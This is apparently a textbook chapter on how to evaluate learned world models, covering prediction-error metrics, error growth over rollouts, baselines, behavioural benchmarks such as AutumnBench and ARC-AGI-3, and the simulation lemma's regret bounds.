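When the simulator provides the true state, the error is easy to interpret. On the grid, a predicted placement is either correct or off by some number of cells. When states mix positions, angles and speeds, the errors need a common scale. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, divide the squared error in each component by that component's variance in the training data. They represent angles by sine and cosine, so that 359 degrees and 1 degree count as close.

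**Pixels.** Error over a whole image mostly measures the background. If each of the 64 cells on the grid is one square of the image, a model that erases the red block from every frame still gets 63 squares right. Lu and colleagues suspected that the Pong ball disappeared for a similar reason, since so small an object contributes little to the training signal. They added a second error term for the ball alone:

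$$E_{\text{region}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} (\hat x_p - x_p)^2$$

Here $B$ is the set of pixels that the ball covers in the true image, $|B|$ is the number of those pixels, and $x_p$ and $\hat x_p$ are the true and predicted values of pixel $p$. Dividing by the size of the region stops a small object from counting for less than a large one. A separate comparison used the same replay data and policy-learning method for all five models, and the extra term raised the real Pong score of four of them by 5.8 to 12.0 points. STORM stayed at −21, probably because its main fault was a poor response to actions.

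The same formula can score a finished model. If the region is the red block's cell, the model that erases the block gets the whole region wrong. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) similarly reports the error in moving regions alongside the error over the whole image.

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to video of real manipulation. It has 335 test recordings of four tasks: picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. People controlled a robot or used their own hands in 275 of them, and a trained policy controlled the robot in the other 60. A world model receives the first image and the recorded actions and generates the rest of the video. The recordings made by people last about two minutes, and about 40 per cent of the attempts in them fail, so a model that always predicts success will score badly.

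The benchmark gives four scores from 0 to 100:

- Physical correctness is the share of attempts' outcomes that match the real ones, such as whether the gripper holds the fruit. A vision-language model judges each one.
- Spatial alignment measures how close the arm or hand and the objects are to their real positions over time.
- Key-area fidelity compares appearance inside the regions that contain the arm or hand and the objects.
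- Multi-view coherence checks the robot's position from three cameras.

Models predicted the arm much better than the object it handled. Over the first 30 seconds with the AgiBot robot, IRASim scored 78.8 for arm alignment and 29.1 for object alignment, and Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. Every model had this gap, on both kinds of robot and on human hands. The arm's motion follows almost directly from the recorded actions, whereas the object's motion depends on contact. In one example, the predicted arm and drawer scored 80.8 for alignment with the real video, but physical correctness was 0 because the predicted drawer stayed open after the robot had closed the real one.

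Duan and colleagues also tested the benchmark's scores. Strongly blurring the background left key-area fidelity at 100, while applying the same blur to the arm and fruit lowered it to 43.7. In 128 comparisons between pairs of predictions, people chose the one the benchmark ranked higher 88 to 93 per cent of the time.

GE-Sim 2.0's lead over IRASim depended on the source of the actions. On full recordings made by people with the AgiBot robot, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 60.3 on physical correctness and IRASim scored 42.1. On recordings made by the trained policy, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 57.0 and IRASim scored 62.2, but the confidence intervals overlap, so IRASim may not be better there. These test recordings are new episodes of tasks the models trained on, so predicting them is closer to interpolation than to handling a new combination.

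Prediction errors measured in different models' latent spaces have no common unit. For example, if model B's encoder outputs the same values as model A's divided by 10, and its predictor is rescaled to match, the two models contain the same information and make equivalent predictions, but B's squared error is 100 times smaller.

In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel without the term that keeps its latent states spread out. The states collapsed, which cut prediction error to about two millionths on four tasks, but planning success fell on every task, in one case from 92 to 2 per cent. The numbers of test episodes differed between models, but this cannot explain a drop that large.

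*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) divides the error by the variance of the true latent states, which removes the effect of scale. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use $R^2$, which is one minus that ratio, and compute it separately for each rollout length. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Across their models and environments, $R^2$ had a rank correlation of 0.81 with accuracy in the true state.

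Even a normalised score can reward a model for leaving things out. If the encoder ignores the blue block, the predictor never has to say where it goes. The experimenter therefore also needs to check what the latent states contain. Cheung and He combine this check with the measurement of error:

1. Freeze the world model and encode real images. Train a small network, the decoder, to recover the true state from these encodings, then freeze it too.
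2. On separate test episodes, apply the decoder to the encoding of the real next image. Its error, $E_{\text{repr}}$, was there before any prediction.
3. Apply the same decoder to the predicted next latent state, which gives $E_{\text{pred}}$.
4. Subtract to find the error that the predictor added, $E_{\text{excess}} = E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}}$.

They applied the method to LeWorldModel in three environments, with a separately trained model for each.

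| Environment | Distance in latent space | $E_{\text{repr}}$ | $E_{\text{pred}}$ | $E_{\text{excess}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 1.123 | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 0.00074 |
| TwoRoom | 3.439 | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | 0.01014 |
| Cube | 0.862 | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.00071 |

Cube has the smallest latent error and by far the largest error in the true state. The decoder could not recover the state well even from encodings of real images, so a predictor that matched those encodings closely still gave inaccurate positions.

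The decoder was not trained on predicted latent states, which may look unlike real ones, so the decoder could be causing part of the excess. Across 15 versions of the PushT model, the excess had a correlation of 0.85 with the latent distance, which does not use the decoder, so the decoder probably contributes little to it there. Decoding also allows the error in each quantity to be measured separately. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that models trained on images often represented velocity badly, which an average over the whole state could hide.

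### One step or many

A one-step test starts every prediction from a true state, whereas in the rollouts that a planner uses, a small error can grow. Let $F$ be the true dynamics, $f$ the learned model and $d_k$ the distance between the predicted state $\hat s_k$ and the true state $s_k$ after $k$ steps with the same actions. Adding and subtracting $f(s_k, a_k)$ splits the next error into two parts:

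$$d_{k+1} \le \underbrace{\lVert f(\hat s_k, a_k) - f(s_k, a_k)\rVert}_{\text{old error, carried forward}} + \underbrace{\lVert f(s_k, a_k) - F(s_k, a_k)\rVert}_{\text{new one-step error}}$$

Suppose the new error is never more than $e$, and the model never enlarges a difference between two states by more than a factor $L$. Then $d_{k+1} \le L d_k + e$. The rollout starts from the true state, so $d_0 = 0$, and the next bounds are $e$, $e(1+L)$ and $e(1+L+L^2)$. After $H$ steps the bound is

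$$d_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

Suppose $e$ is 0.01 of a table's width and $L = 1.1$. After 25 steps the bound is 0.98 of the table's width. With $L = 1$ the errors add up without growing, and the bound after 25 steps is 0.25. With $L = 0.9$ old errors shrink, and the bound never exceeds 0.1.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this kind of analysis to Asadi and colleagues (2018). In *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026), $L$ describes the learned model, as in the derivation above. In *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), $L$ describes the true dynamics, so the proof needs the one-step error at the imagined states $\hat s_k$. A held-out test that starts from true states does not measure that error, so its result fits the learned-model version better.

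*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) expects $L$ to exceed 1 in chaotic systems and in manipulation with much contact. In the grid, for example, a predicted agent that is one row too high while crossing open floor stays one row too high. But if the true agent is pushing a block to the right, the predicted agent walks past the block, and after five pushes the predicted block is five cells from the true one. The paper instead predicts the state several steps ahead in a single calculation, so that no prediction is fed back. This function is harder for the model to learn, and the error can still grow with how far ahead it predicts.

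Measured errors have often grown more slowly than the bound allows. In *DWM*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel on held-out recordings of a two-joint arm under gravity. The error in the joint angles was 0.046 radians after one step and 0.299 after 20. Twenty errors of 0.046 in the same direction would have added up to 0.92. Errors in different directions partly cancel, and gravity or a wall can bring two different states closer together.

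Error growth can also slow because the prediction has become useless. On a version of Push-T with gravity, the same study measured a squared latent error of 0.372 after one step and 1.034 after 20. LeWorldModel's training pushes its latent values towards a variance of 1. If it succeeds, the 20-step rollout was no better than always predicting the average, which would have an error of about 1.

*Rollback* (2026) tested a video model of a tabletop curling task on 64 real episodes. A frozen model's error rose from 12.48 in the first quarter of the rollout to 23.73 in the last, while the error of a model that kept training on new real data rose from 10.50 to 14.47. Some of the second model's advantage may come from having trained on those same episodes.

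Accuracy can also fall much more steeply over several steps than one would expect from a one-step score. In the block test by Kipf and colleagues, the autoencoder model's accuracy fell from 98.7 per cent after one step to 6.5 per cent after ten. If each step had independently matched the one-step accuracy, the model would still have been 88 per cent accurate after ten steps, so its own predictions probably soon became inputs unlike those it had trained on.

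Rollout length can also change the ranking. In *WorldOracle*, GE-Sim 2.0 led at every length, although its combined score fell from 86.1 over ten seconds to 63.4 over 120. Cosmos 3 ranked second up to 60 seconds, but IRASim overtook it at 70. The experimenter should therefore report results at several lengths, including the one the planner will use.

### The average and the worst tenth

A model can have a low average error by getting only the easy cases right. For example, a model that moves the agent correctly but never moves a block is wrong in only 2.3 per cent of right-half transitions. Its error over the worst tenth of placements is 22.8 per cent, because that tenth contains all its mistakes.

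The result depends on what counts as one configuration. If the experimenter groups the same predictions by block arrangement, the error over the worst tenth of arrangements is only 3.2 per cent, because each arrangement includes all 62 agent positions and most of those are far from any block. Noisy error measurements can also distort the result when the sample is small. With 50 configurations, the worst tenth is five, and some of those five will be there by chance. The experimenter can correct for this by choosing the worst configurations with one set of rollouts and measuring their error with another.

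Grouping test episodes by training coverage helps explain where the errors come from. Cheung and He divided the Push-T workspace into an 8×8 grid, counted how often the block appeared in each square in the training data, and grouped the test episodes by the block's starting square. One-step errors in the block's position were larger in the sparsely covered squares, which were mostly near the edges.

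Averaging over actions can hide errors too. Min and colleagues ran several action sequences from the same starting state and split the squared latent error exactly into the error in the average outcome and the error in how the outcomes differ. The error in the average outcome made up 68 per cent of LeWorldModel's error on Push-T after five model steps and 89 per cent on a robot-arm task. In one of 40 comparisons between training methods, the total error fell while the relative error in the differences rose. A planner has to compare actions, so experimenters should report both parts.

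### Baselines to beat

A baseline shows how much of a score is due to an easy test. The usual ones are:

- no change, which predicts that the next state equals the current one;
- constant velocity, which repeats the last movement;
- the training average, which gives the same answer every time.

The skill score, $1 - E_{\text{model}}/E_{\text{baseline}}$, works with any of these baselines and is negative when the model does worse than the baseline. On Push-T, Cheung and He found skills of 0.945 against no change and 0.944 against constant velocity. On Cube, the skills were −0.637 and −0.736, so the model's measured error was 1.6 to 1.7 times that of the baselines. However, the baselines had the true state, while the model's prediction had to pass through the decoder, which caused almost all the error on Cube. The negative scores therefore do not show that the predictor had learned the wrong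 dynamics.

The training average is often too easy to beat on held-out configurations. With the right half held out, the red block's average column in the training placements is 3.85, while every held-out block is in columns 5 to 8. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider add a stronger comparison, a small network that learns directly from the true state. If that network predicts well and the image-based model does not, the problem lies in learning from images, not in the dynamics.

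### Coupled rollouts

In an open-loop test, the actions come from a recording, and a wrong prediction has no effect on what the agent does next. Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company, measures how much a policy's performance suffers when it relies on the model:

1. A fixed policy acts in the real environment and sees real images. Its average return is $R_1$.
2. The policy starts again but now sees only the images that the world model predicts. Each action it chooses is carried out in both the real environment and the model.
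3. The average return in the real environment is now $R_2$, and the score is the retention, $R_2/R_1$.

If the model puts a block in the wrong place, the policy walks to the wrong place and the real return falls. Suppose a scripted policy on the grid pushes the red block to the right wall in 95 of 100 episodes when it sees the true positions, and in 57 when it sees predicted ones. The retention is 57/95 = 0.6. Some environments have random events that even a perfect model cannot predict, so the benchmark gives the model the real observations at fixed intervals. The policy still sees only predictions.

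The method works for any model that can produce an image, and it needs one prediction per real step, whereas Reka estimates that a planner that samples action sequences needs about 10,000 candidate rollouts per step. The benchmark supplies the policy for each of its 125 tracks, so every model is tested with the same policies. These policies must already be good at the task, because a random policy would earn the same return whatever images it received.

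Retention is less useful than per-object error for finding the cause of a failure. It covers only the states that the fixed policy reaches, and a planner would visit others. It can also miss large errors in anything the policy ignores, such as the blue block in the illustration. The experimenter can start coupled rollouts from reserved placements, but should report the results alongside the prediction error, not in place of it.

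### A reporting template for the grid

The report first gives one-step results for the held-out transitions, grouped by what happens in them. The table shows the share of next states that three simple predictors get exactly right. One predicts that nothing changes, one moves the agent but never a block, and one pushes each block as if the other block were absent. The learned model has its own column.

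| What happens | Transitions | Nothing changes | Blocks never move | Blocks ignore each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent steps into an empty cell | 208,528 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The agent walks into the edge | 30,752 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The agent shifts a block | 5,600 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The edge stops a push | 960 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The other block stops a push | 176 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
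| All transitions | 246,016 | 13.0% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Worst tenth of placements | 24,600 | 0% | 77.2% | 99.3% |

The last predictor scores 99.3 per cent even on its worst tenth of placements, so its fault shows only in the row for blocked pushes. The counts cover the whole right-half hold-out. A test set with half of the block arrangements has about half as many transitions of each kind.

The second part records the choices behind the scores and the results for longer rollouts.

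| Item | Entry for the grid |
|---|---|
| Held-out configurations | Both blocks in the right half; 496 block arrangements for validation and 496 for the test |
| Training data | Exploration method, number of transitions and number of training seeds |
| Test policies | Random moves, and a scripted policy that walks to a block and pushes it |
| Rollout error | Distance in cells after 1, 5 and 10 steps, given separately for the agent, the red block and the blue block |
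| Steps outside the hold-out | Share of rollout steps that start after a block has crossed into the left half |
| Summary | Average and worst tenth over block arrangements, with the spread between training seeds |
| Baselines | The three simple predictors, run on the same action sequences |
| Latent models only | Decoder error on real images, beside its error on predicted latent states |
| Coupled rollouts | $R_1$, $R_2$ and the retention for the scripted policy, started from test placements |

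## Testing the model by making the agent act on it

Every score in the reporting template needs a prediction, and some agents never produce one. A language model that plays a game may keep its idea of the rules in plain-text notes or only in its network weights. Other agents write their model as a program. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent writes a Python simulation of a game, checks it against the transitions seen so far, and plans with it before making a move. An experimenter could run that program on reserved placements and score it. But notes, weights and programs have no common output to compare, and people, who often serve as the reference, do not output next frames either.

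However, all of these agents can act. A behavioural test sets a task that an agent can do well only if it has learned how the environment works, and scores the agent's actions. Such tests are less common than tests of prediction. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey, lists 34 benchmarks that score predictions or generated video without an agent taking any action.

### WorldTest

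Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, propose WorldTest, a protocol that never looks inside the agent. It poses questions about the environment as a whole, such as whether one state is reachable from another. On the grid, for example, the agent could be asked to bring a block out of a corner, which is impossible. A recording of one episode cannot settle such a question. WorldTest turns each question into a task:

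$$\tau : (\mathcal{M}, \xi) \mapsto (\mathcal{M}', R, H)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the original environment and $\xi$ holds the details of one test, such as a goal. The function $\tau$ returns a changed environment $\mathcal{M}'$, a scoring rule $R$ and a number of steps $H$. The test then runs as follows.

1. The experimenter tells the agent what kind of task will follow and how the scoring works, but not the particular goal.
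2. The agent explores the original environment without rewards. It may reset the environment to its starting state at any time, and it decides when to stop.
3. The experimenter draws $\xi$ at random and builds the changed environment.
4. The agent settles on a policy for that environment, using whatever it has learned.
5. The agent acts in the changed environment for $H$ steps.
6. The scoring rule turns the record of observations and actions into a number.

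The agent learns the goal only after exploring, so it cannot practice reaching it in step 2. But WorldTest does not hold out any configurations, so the agent may pass through the goal state by chance while exploring. A held-out test also requires keeping the agent away from the test placements during exploration.

### AutumnBench

AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16×16. In 17 of them, the same action in the same state can have different results. The agent can press an arrow key, click on a cell or wait. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in total:

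- **Masked-frame prediction.** The agent steps through a recording in which a mask covers part of the later frames. It then picks the true content of the masked area in the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** The agent plays a version of the world in which one rule changes partway through, and names the first step at which the change shows. The exact step or the one before it earns full credit, an earlier answer earns nothing and a later one earns part.
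- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given target state, without resets.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people, recruited online, and five language models from 2025. People scored 90.2 per cent, and the best model scored 27.5 per cent. They later added a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9 per cent. The last row of the table, for an agent that learns nothing, is calculated from their published figures.

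| Agent | Change detection | Masked frames | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Blind play | 16% | 17% | 40% | 24% |

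The blind scores come from three facts. Warrier and colleagues ran an agent that moved at random for up to 1,000 steps, and it reached the planning goal 39.9 per cent of the time. Guessing among six options is right one time in six. In change detection, random moves triggered the changed rule with a probability of 0.80, and the scoring formula gives late answers at least about 0.2. An agent that moved at random for 1,000 steps and then named the last frame would therefore earn at least about 0.16 on average.

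Three of the five 2025 models scored lower than this blind random agent, and none of the five matched it on planning. The models may have made far fewer moves, but the scoring does not penalise extra moves. The paper reports the random agent's results separately from the models' scores, so the comparison is easy to miss.

To get a human score for each problem, Warrier and colleagues had 20 people attempt it and took the 80th percentile of their scores, because online participants vary in effort. Each model had one run. On a problem with a right-or-wrong score, the 80th percentile gives full marks whenever at least five of the 20 people succeed. If every person had a 40 per cent chance of solving each problem, at least five would succeed on about 95 per cent of problems, and that would be the human score. A model with the same ability and a single run would score about 40 per cent.

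That is the extreme case, and the percentile and the average would be close if people found some problems easy and others impossible. The rule also cannot explain the whole gap, because all six models scored zero on every attempt in 12 of the 43 environments, and more runs would probably have changed little. A fair comparison would give each model 20 runs and apply the same percentile, or report averages for both. Repeated runs would also show how much the wording of the instructions matters. On a subset of 24 problems, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.26 with the original prompt and 0.06 with a reworded one.

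Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5 per cent of people's distinct actions during exploration, but together they made up less than 7 per cent for every 2025 model. Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset at all in 31 of the 43 environments. A reset lets the agent repeat a sequence of moves with one change and see its effect. People seem to have used resets this way, because their moves just before and after a reset overlapped by 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Resets would also matter on the block-pushing grid once both blocks are stuck in corners.

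It is less clear that the lack of resets caused the low scores. Warrier and colleagues also measured how many of each environment's rules took effect at least once during exploration, and found 92.5 per cent for people, 82.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet and between 69 and 78 for the other models. Claude 4 Sonnet reset least and still saw more of the rules than any other model, yet it answered only a quarter of the problems correctly, so much of its loss must have come after exploration. The researchers suggest this is partly because models often kept to the rules they had inferred when later frames contradicted them. They describe the link between resets and understanding as a hypothesis that needs to be tested by experiment.

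### Novel games

AutumnBench follows a proposal by Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*. They argue that most tests examine a model after long training on a familiar environment, whereas people quickly build a model of an unfamiliar one. To measure this ability, they want games that ordinary people can learn easily but that have some rules the player must discover by playing. The set of games should also call for different kinds of model, such as models of physics or of other players' intentions.

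Games become less novel as systems gain experience with them, so Ying and colleagues propose a generator that keeps producing new ones. They would give each agent a limited number of attempts and plot its success against its experience. *AI GameStore* (2026) also limits play, with the same limit for machines and people. Ying and colleagues concede that an agent might adapt without anything like a world model, and that there is no good measure, other than task success, of how well an agent has inferred the rules.

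ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026, is the largest test of this kind. It has 135 hand-made games on a 64×64 grid, of which 25 are public and 110 private. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. Each game has a series of levels, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier levels with new ones. The agent must therefore apply what it has learned to new configurations within a single game.

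The benchmark's report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), scores each completed level by comparing the agent's number of actions, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25 per cent. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and later levels count more. Unlike AutumnBench, this rule penalizes trial and error, including exploratory moves.

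Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A game could enter the benchmark if at least two of the ten solved it completely. The claim that people can solve every game therefore means that at least two of ten testers solved each one, and the score compares the agent with a typical person who completed the level rather than a typical person who tried the game.

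In March 2026 the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. The same model scored 39.9 per cent on AutumnBench, which shows how much results depend on the scoring rules. The ARC Prize results page lists later scores of 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 30.16 for Claude Opus 5, both in July, and 99.95 for GPT-6 in early September. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72. Smaller models remained far behind, with 2.82 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 5.81 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

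ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in one set-up, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The human lead on AutumnBench therefore applies to the models of 2025 and early 2026, and is weak evidence about the best current ones. However, all ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so they leave out some of what AutumnBench covers.

### What a behavioural score mixes together

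An agent can win with a wrong world model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported its character, because the level happened to allow for that mistake. The second level required the real rule, and Opus never recovered. Tests therefore need several levels or starting placements, including some where the likely wrong models lead to different actions than the correct one.

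An agent can also perform poorly with a perfect model. Warrier and colleagues gave a program direct access to the true simulator of each AutumnBench world, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three kinds of task. Its planning search was limited to a depth and breadth of 10, so it could not reach goals that needed longer plans. Its errors on the other tasks came from how it used the simulator, since the simulator was correct.

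A behavioural score thus depends on the quality of the world model, the skill of the planner and the choice of what to explore. With language models, it also depends on memory. The harness, the software that connects a model to a game, determines what the model can carry over from one move to the next. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept only the notes the model wrote, and 99.9 per cent with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning. The model's weights and the games were the same in both cases, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model cannot learn the rules.

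Five controls help to separate these influences.

Blind play, in which an agent moves at random or repeats one key, shows how much of the score needs no learning. ARC-AGI-3's designers ran random play for up to a million steps and allowed at most one random win in 10,000 tries on any level except opening levels. In one game, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) reports that trivial strategies work on all 25 public games, 10 of them in a single blind step. Many of these wins may be on opening levels, and the private games decide the official scores. Liew also found a software fault that bypassed 18 games in one step, which no check of the game rules would have caught.

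Testing an agent without letting it explore first shows how much it knew beforehand. Prior knowledge can also hurt, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 often explained new games by analogy with Tetris or Pong.

The experimenter can give the agent the true rules by replacing its model with the real simulator and keeping its planner. If the agent still fails, the planner is at fault. If the model and planner can't be separated, as in a language model, the experimenter can state the rules in words instead.

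Giving every agent the same recorded transitions removes differences in exploration. This is easy to arrange with some agents. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), an agent first explores without a goal and writes a summary of what it found, which is then added to its instructions for the task. An experimenter could give one agent's summary to another and see whether the second agent improves.

*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the reward an agent loses through poor exploration from the reward it loses through poor use of its knowledge. It does this by calculating how much a perfect player could earn from the states the agent discovered. Suppose the highest possible return is 10, a perfect player restricted to the discovered states could earn 7, and the agent earned 5. The agent then lost 3 through poor exploration and 2 through poor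 use of its knowledge.

A world model written as a program can also be tested directly. Tycho, an agent that builds such a program and tries to falsify it, scored 100 per cent on the public games according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The agent checks the program only against its own recorded history, so the experimenter should also run the program from reserved placements and compare its score there with the agent's behaviour.

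### A pair of behavioural tests for the grid

A behavioural test can focus on the 176 held-out transitions in which one block stops the other. In the first test, the agent must push the red block from row 4, column 5, to the right edge at row 4, column 8. The agent starts from a reserved placement, has 22 moves, and cannot reset. This test has three versions.

| Version | Agent starts at | Blue block at | Shortest solution | Planner with the true rule | Planner whose model ignores blocking |
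|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Row 4, column 4 | Top right corner | 3 moves | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Long | Bottom right corner | Top right corner | 11 moves | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Blocked | Row 4, column 4 | Row 4, column 7 | 11 moves | Succeeds | Fails |

The last two columns assume a planner that searches all placements and always finds the shortest plan, which is feasible on a grid this small. In the blocked version, a model in which blocks don't obstruct each other predicts that three steps to the right will reach the goal. The first step works, but the second moves nothing because the blue block is in the way. A planner that keeps the same model will repeat that push until it runs out of moves. With the true rule, the planner either moves the blue block out of the way first or takes the red one around it.

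The long version tests the planner. An agent that fails both it and the blocked version probably cannot plan 11 moves ahead, while an agent that fails only the blocked version probably has an inaccurate model of pushing. The two versions are not perfectly matched, because the long one has 35 shortest solutions and the blocked one only 8. A planner that samples a few hundred of the 4.2 million possible sequences could miss all 8 even with a perfect model. The experimenter should therefore also run the same planner with the real simulator.

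In the second test, the agent watches a recording of 20 moves, without planning any itself, and names the first move, if any, that breaks the pushing rule it learned. At move 6, someone pushes the red block against the blue one and neither moves, as the original rule requires. The rule then changes so that two blocks can move together, and at move 14 the same push shifts both. An agent with the right model names move 14, but one whose model ignores blocking expects the red block to shift at move 6 and names that move instead.

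The rule never changes in half of the recordings. An agent that always reports a change, or never does, will be wrong on all of one half, so the experimenter should score the two halves separately. Letting the agent choose its own moves, as in AutumnBench, also tests whether it tries the informative push, which random moves seldom produce.

To check the role of exploration, the experimenter runs both tests twice. In the first run, each agent explores the training placements for 2,000 moves. In the second, every agent receives the same 2,000 recorded transitions, including 20 blocked pushes. If an agent reports move 6 after its own exploration but move 14 after the shared recording, it could learn the rule but had not gathered the evidence, so better exploration would help it more than a better model. If it reports move 6 both times, exploration was not the problem.

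## Whether lower held-out error means better decisions

The two kinds of test give each model two scores, its prediction error on the reserved placements and the agent's success rate there. Prediction error takes much less work to measure, so it would be convenient to choose between models by error alone. A theorem called the simulation lemma supports this within limits, but in several experiments the models with lower error did not lead to better decisions.

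### The simulation lemma

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the lemma in 2002. It limits how much a policy's performance in a model can differ from its performance in the real environment. Performance here is the value $V(\pi, M)$, the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the value cannot exceed $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

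The lemma measures a model's error by total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the model and in the environment. Every move on the grid has a single outcome, so TV is 0 when the predicted placement is right and 1 when it is wrong. An average TV of 0.01 means one wrong prediction per 100 steps.

Rigter and colleagues prove the version that underlies WAKER by comparing the same policy, run from the same start, in the real environment $M$, with transitions $T$, and in the model $\hat M$, with transitions $\hat T$.

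1. The policy chooses its first action in the same way in both runs, so the expected first reward is the same. The values can differ only through what follows.
2. That difference has two parts. One is the effect of a single wrong prediction, $\gamma\,(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T} V(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T} V(s'))$, where $V(s')$ is the real value of continuing from $s'$. The other is the gap between model and reality from the next state onwards, multiplied by $\gamma$.
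3. The remaining gap splits in the same way at every later step. Each split adds one more single-prediction term and multiplies the rest by $\gamma$ again, so the rest shrinks to nothing.
4. The sum of the single-prediction terms is $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times their average over $d(\pi, \hat M)$, the states and actions that the policy visits in the model, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.
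5. Since $V$ lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, a wrong prediction changes its expected value by at most $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}$ times the TV.

Let $e_\pi$ be the average TV over the states and actions in step 4. Together these steps give the lemma:

$$\left| V(\pi, M) - V(\pi, \hat M) \right| \le \frac{2\gamma\, e_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

### From the lemma to a bound on regret

Regret is the value an agent loses by acting on its model. It is the real value of the best policy, $\pi^*$, minus the real value of $\hat\pi$, the policy that is best inside the model. Adding and subtracting the values inside the model gives

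$$\text{regret} = \big[V(\pi^*, M) - V(\pi^*, \hat M)\big] + \big[V(\pi^*, \hat M) - V(\hat\pi, \hat M)\big] + \big[V(\hat\pi, \hat M) - V(\hat\pi, M)\big].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy beats $\hat\pi$ inside the model. Each of the other two compares one policy in the model and in reality, so the lemma applies to both. During reward-free exploration nobody knows the task, and therefore nobody knows $\pi^*$ or $\hat\pi$. Rigter and colleagues replace both with the policy $\pi^{\text{expl}}$ that makes the model's expected error as large as possible:

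$$\text{regret} \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; e_{\pi^{\text{expl}}}$$

This holds for every reward function, which is why WAKER tries to reduce the largest error over all configurations.

The bound quickly becomes useless as the agent looks further ahead. With an error of 0.01, it allows a regret of 3.6 out of a possible 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it allows a regret of 396, although regret cannot exceed 100. It guarantees a regret of at most a tenth of the maximum at $\gamma = 0.99$ only if the model makes no more than about one mistake in 4,000 steps.

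Part of this looseness comes from the proof. Values are never negative, so the factor of 2 in step 5 is unnecessary, and dropping it halves the bound. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a version that is tight even in its constants and grows more slowly than in proportion to the error. The saving comes from counting a loss only once. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at every state and action, the imagined and real runs can stay identical for $t$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$. Summing the rewards at stake after they part gives

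$$\left| V(\pi, \hat M) - V(\pi, M) \right| \le \frac{\gamma \epsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,(1 - \gamma(1-\epsilon))}.$$

The table applies this limit twice, once for each policy in the regret.

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Regret bound of Rigter and colleagues, error 0.01 | Sharper bound, error at most 0.01 everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 15.2 | 6.4 |
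| 0.99 | 100 | 396 | 99.5 |

Even the sharper bound allows an almost total loss at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the worst case, a one per cent error can ruin a plan that must work for 100 steps.

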